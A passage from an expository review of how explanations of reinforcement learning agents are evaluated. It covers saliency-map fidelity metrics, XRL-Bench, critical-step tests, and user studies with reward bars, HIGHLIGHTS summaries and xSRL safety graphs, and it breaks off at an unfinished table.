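Going up has an advantage of 3 − 2 = 1 on the full screen. With the score display covered, the advantage is still 2 − 1 = 1, but with the fruit covered it falls to 2 − 1.67 = 0.33. A map that ranks the score display first can therefore score well when the metric is based on state value and badly when it is based on advantage. The benchmark approximates state value with the value of the chosen action, which is imperfect because that value includes the advantage.

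Huber and colleagues filled the hidden pixels with solid black, which is close to the background colour of most Atari games, in one version and with random noise in the other. With two outputs and two kinds of filler, each method received four scores in each game.

### How the filler changes the ranking

The Pac-Man scores show how much these choices matter. The table gives averages over 1,000 states and uses the SLIC version of LIME. The last two rows come from a follow-up experiment in which Huber and colleagues changed the colour or type of disturbance used to make the maps.

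| Method | State value, black | State value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
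| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |

With black filler, SARFA scored 1.70 on advantage, compared with 0.06 for maps of random numbers. Occlusion Sensitivity scored 3.08 on state value. This fits how the two methods work, since SARFA discounts anything that affects all actions equally. None of the SARFA maps of Pac-Man that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the score display, though maps from the other methods often did.

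With noise as the filler, the same Occlusion maps for the same agent scored 0.54 on state value, below the 0.85 of random maps. When Huber and colleagues made new maps with grey squares instead of black ones, the score with noise filler rose to 2.98 and the score with black filler fell to 0.32, again below random maps. A researcher who ran only one version of the metric would judge one Occlusion variant excellent and the other useless, and which one came out ahead would depend on the metric's filler.

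Maps made with black squares record how the network responds to black squares, so they unsurprisingly predict its response to a black screen. The black version of the metric therefore partly measures a method's self-consistency. Maps made with blurring also did well with one filler and badly with the other, although blurring was supposed to avoid dependence on a colour.

In two of the other games, Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps narrowly beat all five original methods when the metric tracked advantage and used noise as the filler. In Breakout, LIME did best on most of the scores.

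The size of the scores is also hard to interpret. Huber and colleagues divided each state-value curve by the agent's output on the full screen, so every curve ends at 1. An area of 3.08 under the curve therefore means that the agent valued many partly uncovered screens more highly than the full one. A map whose first few pixels restored the agent's full-screen valuation exactly would score only about 1. The metric is questionable because it scores maps higher when they lead the agent to overestimate its position on screens the game would never display.

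Huber and colleagues chose this scaling because it gave the smallest spread in scores. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 would have been easier to read, but some agents gave the hidden screen a higher value than the full one, which inverted the curve. Low spread is a debatable criterion, because dividing by a large number shrinks the spread without making the metric more valid.

They also tuned each method on the insertion metric, trying 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states. This is fairer than the common practice of adjusting settings until the maps look sensible, but the benchmark then ranks methods on the same measure used to tune them. They also limited computing time to about three seconds per map. SARFA's best setting, which disturbed very small circles, had a tuning score of 7.03 but took 12 seconds, so the benchmark used a setting that scored 1.46.

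Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the five methods identifies the most relevant part of the screen in general. Each can help answer only a narrower question. In Pac-Man, for instance, SARFA with black circles estimates which objects' presence affected the choice of action, because painting an object black more or less deletes it. They advise researchers to decide on a question before choosing a method.

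### Masking numerical inputs

Many agents receive a list of numbers instead of a screen. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared explanation methods on four such environments, including LunarLander and a commercial basketball game, as well as on two Atari games. The methods assign an importance to each input feature, such as the lander's angle, and four measures score their fidelity:

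- AIM replaces the most important features with zeros and records how often the agent still chooses the same action. Lower is better.
- AUM does the same to the least important features. Higher is better.
- PGI adds a little random noise to the most important features and records how much the agent's output changes. Higher is better.
- PGU adds the noise to the least important features. Lower is better.

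Each score combines the results for every possible number of altered features. Another measure, relative input stability, tests whether small changes to the input produce large changes in the explanation.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same explanations. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, TabularSHAP had the best AIM (0.134) and AUM (0.960) scores of all seven methods. But its PGI was 0.452 and its PGU 0.522, so noise on the features it ranked as unimportant affected the agent more than noise on those it ranked as important. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise, whose effects they consider unpredictable in complex models.

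Using zeros is at least as questionable. In CartPole, zeros describe an upright, still pole on a cart in the middle of its track. In LunarLander, a zero for the angle means the lander is level. Replacing a feature with zero therefore makes the agent's situation look better than it is instead of removing information.

TabularSHAP, Xiong and colleagues' own method, scored best in seven of the eight comparisons on AIM and AUM, two measures they also devised. It explains a set of decision trees trained to imitate the agent, so its success depends partly on how well the trees imitate it. They scored every method under two definitions of an important feature, one that considered whether the feature's influence was positive or negative and one that ignored this, and reported the better result. This favours methods that can produce negative importances. SARFA and Noise Sensitivity can't, so the two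 definitions are identical for them.

SARFA had the worst AIM of the seven methods in LunarLander, although it had the best advantage scores with black filler in three of Huber's four games. The two benchmarks used different agents, inputs and measures, so neither result refutes the other. However, a developer could not infer from one benchmark how a method would do on the other.

### Replacing critical actions with random ones

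Some explanations mark moments in an episode instead of parts of the input. StateMask, by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), trains a second network to find time steps at which the agent could act at random without affecting its final reward. The remaining steps are the critical ones.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, describe how to test such claims. A program slides a window of fixed length along a recorded episode and picks the position with the highest average importance. It replays the episode up to that window, makes the agent act at random inside it, and then lets the agent finish normally. If the steps were critical, the reward should change a lot. Write d for the average change in reward, d_max for the largest possible change, l for the length of the window and L for the length of the episode:

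fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

The second term corrects for the size of the window, because random behaviour over a long stretch would damage almost any episode. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent loses 60 of a possible 100 points when it acts randomly in a 20-step window. The score is log(0.6) − log(0.1), or about 1.79. If the agent loses 90 points with an 80-step window, the score is only 0.81. A score of 0 means that the share of reward lost equals the share of steps disturbed.

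Over 500 episodes per task, a simplified version of StateMask scored about as well as the original and took 16.8% less time to train. Both versions learn by substituting random actions, which the fidelity test also does, so the similarity between method and metric may have inflated their scores, as it did for black Occlusion.

The test gives good evidence that a moment mattered to the outcome, but it doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. A step on a narrow ledge is critical for any agent, because a random move there means a fall. Two agents that cross the ledge for different reasons could therefore receive the same explanation and score.

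*RICE* also tests an explanation by resuming the agent's training from the steps it marks as critical. In a driving simulation, the agent's reward rose from 10.30 to 17.03 when training resumed from those steps, and to 11.72 when it resumed from randomly chosen ones. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the corresponding rewards were about 3,664 and 3,649, a negligible difference. An explanation that passes this test is useful for training, whether or not a person could learn anything from it.

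### Fidelity tests in 2025 and 2026

According to the 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues, the usual way to measure fidelity for agents is still to remove what an explanation marks as important and measure the damage. A second test removes the unimportant parts and checks that little changes. For surrogate policies, Qian and colleagues and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) still use the share of matching actions. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which evaluates sets of example episodes, defines fidelity differently, as a score based on how rewards vary across the episodes. Fidelity scores from these papers are not comparable.

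Insertion and deletion curves are still common too. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) used both to compare their own method, VisionMask, with SARFA, RISE, LIME and the blurring method. VisionMask trains a network to mark pixels so that an agent shown only those pixels still picks the same action. The insertion metric measures something close to this, so a high score confirms that the training worked but is weaker evidence that VisionMask explains agents better than the other methods do.

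For image classifiers, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports insertion and deletion scores separately from scores for whether a map falls on the right object. A classifier may recognise a boat by the water around it. A faithful map would then highlight the water, while a map highlighting the boat would look right without being faithful. Similarly, if an agent plays Pong by following its opponent's paddle, a faithful map would highlight that paddle.

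Running several metrics does not settle which saliency method is best, because the metrics can disagree in principle as well as in practice. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine three criteria for evaluating explanations of predictions by models in general. One criterion measures whether the marked features are enough to support the prediction, and another measures whether the prediction weakens without them. They prove that any two of the three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

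Insertion and deletion could give opposite results for the same saliency map in a game. Suppose an agent can locate a hidden enemy from either its shadow or its footprints, and the map marks only the shadow. The map does well on insertion, because showing the agent the shadow alone is enough to produce the usual action. It fails on deletion, because the agent can still use the footprints when the shadow is removed. Whether the map is faithful depends on whether it is meant to show that the shadow was sufficient for the action or that it was necessary. Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of criterion by what the explanation is meant to show and what people will use it for. This is a more demanding version of Huber's advice to start with a question, and few papers on agents follow it.

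### Pixel rankings and human readers

Xiong and colleagues deliberately left people out of their benchmark because human studies are costly, risk rewarding persuasive explanations, and give results that vary with the participants' skill. These are fair reasons to measure fidelity separately, but a fidelity score still does not show how readers respond to an explanation.

The insertion metric uses only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. A map with a single bright spot on a dark screen therefore gets the same score as one with a faint glow over half the screen, if both rank the pixels in the same order. But a viewer could easily think the first shows that the agent relies on one object and the second that it relies on nothing in particular. A map can also score well by marking scattered pixels that no viewer would recognise as an object.

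The survey by Cheng and colleagues points out that a viewer who doesn't know the game may easily recognise a highlighted object but not see why it matters. Critical time steps are even harder to interpret, because the viewer has to look through many separate frames and work out the strategy that connects them. Puri and colleagues tested SARFA's maps with chess players, but the players were solving puzzles, so the results concern whether the maps helped them find good moves.

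## Test scores and written answers from non-experts watching a strategy game agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations of an agent on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. They compared two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and reward bars, and collected test scores and written answers.

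The researchers built a simple strategy game so that all participants would consider the same decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack an object in one of the four quadrants around it. It gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its friends do. If it destroys its target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

Participants worked through 14 of the agent's decisions. For each one, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, wrote down why, and then saw what it did. A control group saw only the action and its effect on the score. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. Because participants saw these explanations after making each prediction, the explanations could help only with later predictions. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its choices.

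### Splitting expected reward into bars

An action-value is a single number, so it does not reveal whether an agent hopes to gain something or to avoid a loss. Reward decomposition splits the number by type of reward. The tank agent had six types, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A separate network estimated the future reward of each type c, and the agent chose the action with the largest total:

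Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all reward types c

The interface drew each Q_c as a bar. In this invented example, the agent can attack an enemy fort or an enemy tank that threatens a friendly city. The two omitted types are zero for both actions.

| Reward type | Attack fort | Attack tank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 45 | 20 | +25 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 75 | 40 | +35 |
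| Friendly fort damaged | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Town or city damaged | −40 | −15 | −25 |
| Total | 70 | 35 | +35 |

The bars include rewards from later moves, so attacking the tank still earns points for forts. The agent prefers the fort even though it expects more damage to the city. For comparisons with many reward types, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, suggest showing only the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. Here one advantage is enough, since the 35 points for destroying forts exceed the 25 lost on the city.

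Researchers still use the method, and Saulières lists several works that combine it with other explanations. *TalkToAgent* (2025) prompts a language model to split the code of a reward function into named components. Previously, a person who knew the task had to do this.

### Turning descriptions into scores

Before scoring the final descriptions, Anderson and colleagues coded them, which means they labelled pieces of text using a codebook, a list of labels with definitions and examples. Their codebook had 18 labels, such as "maximises score". Two researchers independently labelled the same 20% of the answers and measured their agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels both applied divided by the number at least one applied. If one researcher gives an answer three labels and the other gives it two of the same three, their agreement is 67%. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with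 Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer version of the study, reports agreement of 90.2%. One researcher then coded the remaining answers.

Each label carried points, and participants earned 25 for each of four ideas: that the agent behaves consistently, that it maximises its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler insights earned 5 or 10 extra points, and most misconceptions lost them 5 or 15. Suppose someone wrote that the agent always attacks whichever enemy earns the most points but tries to keep its own tank alive. That answer would score 60, with 75 points for the first three ideas and 15 deducted for the mistaken belief about self-preservation.

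Only the group shown both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, compared with a typical spread of about 31 points within each group. This does not show that the two explanations together were better than reward bars alone. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.086). The combined group also saw four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group saw one.

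The labels help explain the higher scores. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who noticed a flaw that the researchers call paranoia had also seen the bars. The bars showed large predicted losses from harming friends even when the agent was attacking an enemy, although the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend if it had a choice. This happened because the agent learned with SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including occasional random moves. Some of those moves hit friends, and the trained agent's estimates still included the resulting losses even though it no longer made random moves.

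The evidence that saliency maps gave people a different kind of insight is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. Half of all participants had seen them, so if the maps had no effect, there would still be a roughly 15% chance that 10 or more of the 15 had seen them.

### Where the explanations helped and where they got in the way

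No group was clearly best at predicting overall, and none improved over the 14 decisions. But the results varied greatly between decisions, and the participants' written reasons may explain why.

Reward bars seemed to help when an enemy tank was on the map. The two groups that saw them had the highest scores at all three decisions involving tanks. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, and none of its six reward types involves them, but many participants expected it to destroy a weak tank or rescue a threatened city. At one of these decisions, 77% of participants were wrong, and about two-thirds of those who were right had seen reward bars.

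At another decision, everyone who had only reward bars was wrong. The agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, possibly because of the agent's own health, which the saliency maps included. Some people with both explanations worked this out, but even their group as a whole did no better than guessing.

At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to information overload. The scores alone are weak evidence of overload, because this pattern would appear by chance about once in 14 decisions if all four groups were equally good. But other data support it, since the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together, and some of its members complained that the display was confusing.

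The answers at one of these decisions also show that a participant can describe the agent well and still predict its action incorrectly. A control participant predicted the target correctly, reasoning that it had the lowest health of any enemy. A participant given both explanations wrote that the agent attacks enemies with more health, and chose the wrong target. The scoring scheme gives credit for the second participant's belief because the agent generally does prefer targets with more health.

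Anderson and colleagues also found from the written reasons that people with reward bars often predicted the agent's action by imagining what its next bars would look like. People with only reward bars did this in an average of 3.5 of the 14 decisions, compared with 1.0 for people with only saliency maps. The group with only reward bars also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group, perhaps because the bars took up their attention.

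### Cherries and pellets

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) also found, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, that the value of an explanation depends on the situation. Forty participants watched short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, each ending just before an important move. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and half saw saliency maps of the same moments, made by masking one object at a time. The screenshot group predicted 56.5% of the moves correctly and the map group 58.0%, a difference that was not significant.

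The maps may have been hard to read. In an earlier task, the same people judged whether a set of maps came from the clip they had just watched, and were right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps also replaced the screenshots, so the group given maps could no longer see walls or recognisable objects when making its predictions.

Results differed greatly between clips, which the averages don't show. The screenshot group did significantly better on one of the ten clips, and the map group on two. In one of the clips where the map group did better, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets, and the agent went down. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60% predicted down, and the objects they circled and the reasons they wrote focused on the pellets.

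With ten clips, one of the three differences could easily be due to chance. But the written answers make it plausible that people with screenshots expected the agent to have the same goals as a human player. The answers don't establish that the agent went down to get the pellets, which Iyer and colleagues could have tested by removing the pellets and checking whether it still went down.

### Did people use the explanation?

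Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, coded written answers to see whether people reasoned with the information they were given. Their method trains extra models alongside the agent. Each model estimates how strongly one source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object, affects the agent in each state. A program uses these models to compare the agent's route with an alternative and produces a one-sentence explanation, for example that going down passes dangerous blue obstacles and going up feels safer.

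The 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers made everyone's first prediction wrong by deciding which object was dangerous only after the participant had answered. The table shows how many participants got both of the next two predictions right.

| Explanation | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Generated sentence | 18 of 21 |
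| Average action-values of the two routes | 14 of 21 |
| Heat map of state values | 12 of 19 |
| None | 11 of 20 |

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant.

Three of the researchers independently coded all the written answers, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. They recorded whether people referred to objects, rewards, the goal or the agent's earlier behaviour. In the group that read sentences, 71% used the kinds of information their explanation contained, compared with 28% of the group that saw action-values and 21% of the group that saw heat maps. Most people in the last two groups apparently got little from their explanations and relied heavily on what they had seen the agent do before.

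This is a reasonable account of why the scores differed, but the comparison favours the sentences. They describe both objects and rewards, while the other two explanations show only rewards, so a remark about a blue square could count as using a sentence but not as using a heat map. Of the participants who used the information in the sentences, 84.6% got both predictions right, almost the same as the 85.7% for everyone who read them. If using the information raised the scores, participants who used it should have done better than the rest of their group.

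### Hindsight, expectations and small groups

People who explain a choice after making it may give a sensible reason instead of the real one. Anderson and colleagues limited this problem by asking for reasons straight after each prediction, before participants knew whether they were right. The final descriptions are more vulnerable to it because participants wrote them after seeing all 14 outcomes. The researchers also had hindsight, since they tried to explain unusual scores after seeing which decisions had produced them.

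Coders' expectations can also bias how they interpret the answers. One of the two coders who established the agreement rate for the descriptions had helped design the agent. Coders can often tell which explanation a participant saw, because only someone who has seen reward bars is likely to mention them. A high agreement rate does not remove this bias, since two people with the same expectations will tend to agree. The text also doesn't always show how a participant reasoned. Someone who mentions a fort's size and health may have been thinking of a saliency map or just looking at the screen.

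Coding takes a lot of work, which encourages small studies. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up in which two groups of 11 people saw different explanations of agents. One group made 48 statements that drew on the explanations, and the other made 20. A few talkative people could produce much of such a gap, so it helps that the researchers also counted how many people made at least one such statement, which was 10 of 11 in one group and 5 of 11 in the other. Small samples remain common, and *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports user studies with 20 and 21 participants.

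Even so, the written answers led to a better way of using explanations. Dodge and colleagues noticed that participants were struggling to work out how to study an agent, so they gave people a fixed series of questions to answer about its decisions. In a later experiment, people who followed this procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with an agent, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations but no questions. The group with the questions also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

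### Better scores from untested explanations

Anderson and colleagues tried to make their explanations faithful by avoiding simplifications, but they did not test whether this worked. This matters less for the reward bars, because the agent adds up the same numbers to choose its action. The bars can still be wrong about the future, as the paranoia example shows. The saliency maps are more doubtful. They record how the agent's estimates change when an object changes, but the researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which suggests more than that.

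The training method also affects what reward bars mean. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found that bars helped people identify the priorities of driving and Pac-Man agents. They describe the bars as faithful, but trained their agents with HRA, a method in which each network estimates future reward as if the agent will go on to maximise only that network's type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues had shown that this can make the bars misleading. Their HRA agent stood beside some treasure and kept walking into a wall, because its bars included reward for both the treasure and some gold that it never went to collect.

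A higher test score means that people's answers moved closer to the answer key, so its usefulness depends on where the key came from. If the key is the agent's next action, an unfaithful explanation will often lead people to the wrong answer, though they can still be right for the wrong reason. In the tank study, the key for grading descriptions was less independent, because its four main ideas were what the designers wanted the agent to do. If the designers were mistaken about the agent, an explanation that encouraged the same mistake would have raised scores. Septon and colleagues worked out their Pac-Man agents' priorities partly from action-values, which the bars also display, so participants who saw the bars had some of the evidence behind the answer key.

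Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked the fidelity of the extra models, but not of the sentences. In the grid world, the models' combined estimates matched the agent's action 72% of the time, or 76% with a trained classifier. The participants' scores add little to this evidence, because a person who knew which objects were dangerous could have written the same sentences without using the models, and participants would presumably have predicted the agent's moves just as well.

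## Fidelity checks and user studies on the same explanations

Few projects check an explanation method's fidelity and also test it on people. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) did both for video summaries and saliency maps of Pac-Man agents. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) did both for graphs that describe agents trained to avoid danger. In both projects, the two kinds of result are hard to combine because participants saw slightly different explanations from the ones the researchers had checked for fidelity.

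### Choosing which moments of play to show

A recording of an agent's play is usually too long to watch, so a strategy summary shows a few short clips. Amir and Amir (2018) devised HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks clips around the states where the choice of action matters most. It defines a state's importance as the gap between the highest and lowest action-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

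This worked poorly in the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions. Two of the three agents that Huber and colleagues trained were clearly biased against certain actions, and an agent that rarely tries an action may have an arbitrary estimate of its value. They therefore compared the best action with the second best:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

The change can reverse the order of two states. Suppose four actions in one state have values of 60, 58, 55 and −40. The original importance is 100, but the revised importance is only 2, because three actions are about equally good. In another state, with values of 60, 30, 28 and 25, the original importance is 35 and the revised one is 30. The revised formula can also underrate a state when two actions have the same effect, as "left" and "up-left" often do in this game. If going left is the only way to survive, both actions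 have a high value and the state's importance is close to zero.

Important states often look alike, so the study used a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which skips any state that looks too similar to one already in the summary. Huber's team recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's play, ranked the states and applied this rule from the top of the list down. Each summary contained five states, with ten steps of play before and after each one, so participants saw about 1% of the recording.

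### Passing relevance back to the pixels

The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which does not disturb the input. It starts with the value of the chosen action at the network's output and passes this number back through the layers until every pixel has a share. Write R_k for the relevance of neuron k, and z_jk for the amount that neuron j in the layer below contributed to k's activation, with negative contributions set to zero. The share that k passes to j is:

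R(j←k) = R_k × z_jk / Σ z_ik, summed over all neurons i that feed into k

If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, the inputs receive 7.5, 2.5 and 0. On a Pac-Man screen, this rule highlights a large area containing many objects. To get maps that people could read more quickly, Huber and colleagues changed the rule between the convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of the image. There, each neuron passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most, so the three inputs above would receive 10, 0 and 0. The resulting maps concentrate on the area around Pac-Man.

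They then ran the sanity check, randomising the regular agent's network layer by layer and comparing maps over 1,000 states. The maps became less like the originals as more layers were randomised, so they depend on what the network learned. However, they depended too little on the last layers, which turn the detected patterns into a value for each action, so the maps look much the same whichever action they are meant to explain. This is a particular problem when they are combined with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects the moments when the choice of action matters most.

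### What the Pac-Man participants learned

For the user study, Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups. The groups saw either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps laid over the video in green. Everyone first played the game and passed a quiz on its rules.

The three agents had different rewards. One earned the normal game points, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one had a large extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. For each agent, participants described its strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct answer. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average score in its recording.

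| Measure | Random clips | Random clips with maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object selection score | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after describing agents (out of 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved object selection, both without maps (effect size 0.34, p = 0.008) and with maps in both groups (0.58). At these effect sizes, a random person from the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group would outscore a random person from the other group about 67% of the time without maps and 79% with them, counting ties as half. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also helped people choose the better agent when there were no maps (effect size 0.30, p = 0.014), but the difference with maps was not significant (0.13, p = 0.18). Satisfaction was significantly higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV after the first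 task but not after the second.

Adding saliency maps had mixed results. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those who also saw maps wrote somewhat better descriptions (2.13 against 1.50), but the evidence is weak (effect size 0.195, p = 0.088). Maps may also have helped people who saw random clips choose the better agent (effect size 0.21, p = 0.062).

In the same random-clip groups, however, the object selection score was half as high with maps as without them. The study reports no significant effect, but the test was only for an improvement. Its p-value of 0.965 implies that a test for harm would have given about 0.035. That comparison was unplanned, so it is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that unhelpful maps are harmless.

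Many participants may have ignored the maps, since fewer than one in three of their justifications in the first task mentioned the green highlighting. Others may have misread them. In pilot studies, some people thought well of an agent whose map was bright in many places because they inferred that it was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. Even a perfectly faithful map could lead to this mistake.

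### Combining the Pac-Man results

Huber and colleagues' sanity check tested the fidelity of the maps, but the clearest result of their user study was that the choice of clips helped people most. The clips accurately show what the agent did because they are taken from real play. They could still mislead viewers about the agent's usual behaviour, because five critical moments are not a representative sample. The study did not measure whether this happened.

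The small effect of the maps has at least two possible explanations: they may misdescribe the agent, or people may be unable to use them. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that doubtful fidelity was part of the problem. Those doubts were one reason Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with reward bars, which worked much better. But they also switched from videos to still images and asked about the agents' priorities, a question that suits reward bars, so the improvement does not show that low fidelity caused the maps' small effect.

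Written descriptions improved mainly because people with maps noted that the agent focused on the area around Pac-Man, which earned a point under the scoring scheme. Two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote that scheme. The maps' focus on Pac-Man depends partly on the propagation rule, since the standard rule highlighted a much larger area of the same screen. Participants may therefore have scored better by repeating what the maps showed, whether or not it was true of the agents.

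### Graphs of agents that must avoid danger

Shefin and colleagues worked with agents that have to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Their method, xSRL, groups similar states into a node with a short English label, and draws arrows to show which actions lead from one node to another and how often. An earlier method called CAPS produces such graphs already. xSRL adds two numbers to each node, the expected future reward and the expected future cost of safety violations, or risk. A separate network learns to estimate the risk:

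Q_risk(s, a) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Here c₀ is the cost of any safety violation at the current step, c₁ the cost at the next step, and so on. Each node shows the average risk of its states, which can hide a dangerous one. If nine states have a risk of 0.05 and the tenth has a risk of 0.95, the node shows 0.14.

The study tested an ordinary agent, the same agent under attack, and three agents protected against attacks. During an attack, a hostile program replaces some of the agent's actions with harmful ones. Two of the protected agents, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, have a separate safety policy that can take over from the normal one. For these two, the graph also marks which policy made most of the decisions at each node. The third, SQRL, learned the task and safety together.

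To measure fidelity, Shefin's team compared the graphs with about 2,000 steps of each agent's behaviour and averaged the results over five graphs per agent. The graphs correctly predicted 63.4% of the ordinary agent's actions, and 42.8% when it was under attack. Some of this drop is expected because the attacker's interference makes behaviour harder to predict. The graphs correctly predicted between 31.7% and 34.3% of the three protected agents' actions.

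The graphs identified which policy was in control 94.7% of the time for RRL-MF and 59.2% of the time for AdvExRL. The RRL-MF figure is less impressive than it looks because the normal policy took most of the actions, so a graph that always identified that policy as in control would also have done well.

For risk, the study reports the typical error relative to the scale of the values. This error ranged from 33.2% for AdvExRL to 62.8% for SQRL. *xSRL* states in its introduction that the error is below 33.5% even under attack, but only one of the five agents had an error that low.

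Shefin and colleagues also used a graph to plan an attack on the ordinary agent at its high-risk nodes. At an attack rate of 50%, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. This shows that the agent was vulnerable at those nodes, but the experiment varied the attack rate and the protection, not the choice of states. Attacking the same number of randomly chosen states would have shown whether the high-risk nodes were unusually weak points.

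### The xSRL user studies

The user studies had 270 participants, 30 in each of nine groups. Each group saw one of three explanations for one of the three protected agents. The explanations were the reward and risk values for single states, the CAPS graph, and the full xSRL graph. Participants said what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They answered these questions about the agent under attack, both with and without protection.

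| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected | Correct answers, protected |
|---|---|---|
| Values for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that xSRL is the most effective of the three. But xSRL and CAPS tied for unprotected agents, and xSRL's lead for protected agents was about 10 answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. The advantage of graphs over single-state values is more convincing, at least for unprotected agents, where graphs led by about 33 answers.

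It is also unclear how much any of the explanations helped, because no group saw only the videos. Before answering, all participants had watched videos in which the agent failed under attack without protection and succeeded with protection. By contrast, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compared 37 people who received explanations with 33 who did not.

In a final question, participants chose whether the protected or the unprotected agent was safer. Their answers and the fidelity scores are confusing when read together.

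| Protected agent | Actions matched | Risk error | Questions right with xSRL | Safer agent chosen with xSRL | Safer agent chosen with single-state values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 81.1% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 76.7% |

People answered more questions correctly about the agents whose risk estimates were more accurate, but with only three agents, this order would arise by chance one time in six. The pattern did not hold when people chose the safer agent. Those who saw single-state values for AdvExRL had the most accurate risk estimates of the three groups, but did no better than guessing at this task.

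The graphs also matched only about a third of the protected agents' actions, yet people who saw them got more than three-quarters of the questions right. If participants had relied on the graphs to predict specific actions, they should have made more mistakes. They may have used only the graphs' broad outline, or relied on their memory of the videos.

### Four possible outcomes

Treating fidelity and helpfulness as yes-or-no questions simplifies them, but it makes clear what a researcher can infer from each combination. An explanation counts as helpful here if people who see it do better on a task than people who don't.

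| | Helpful | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|
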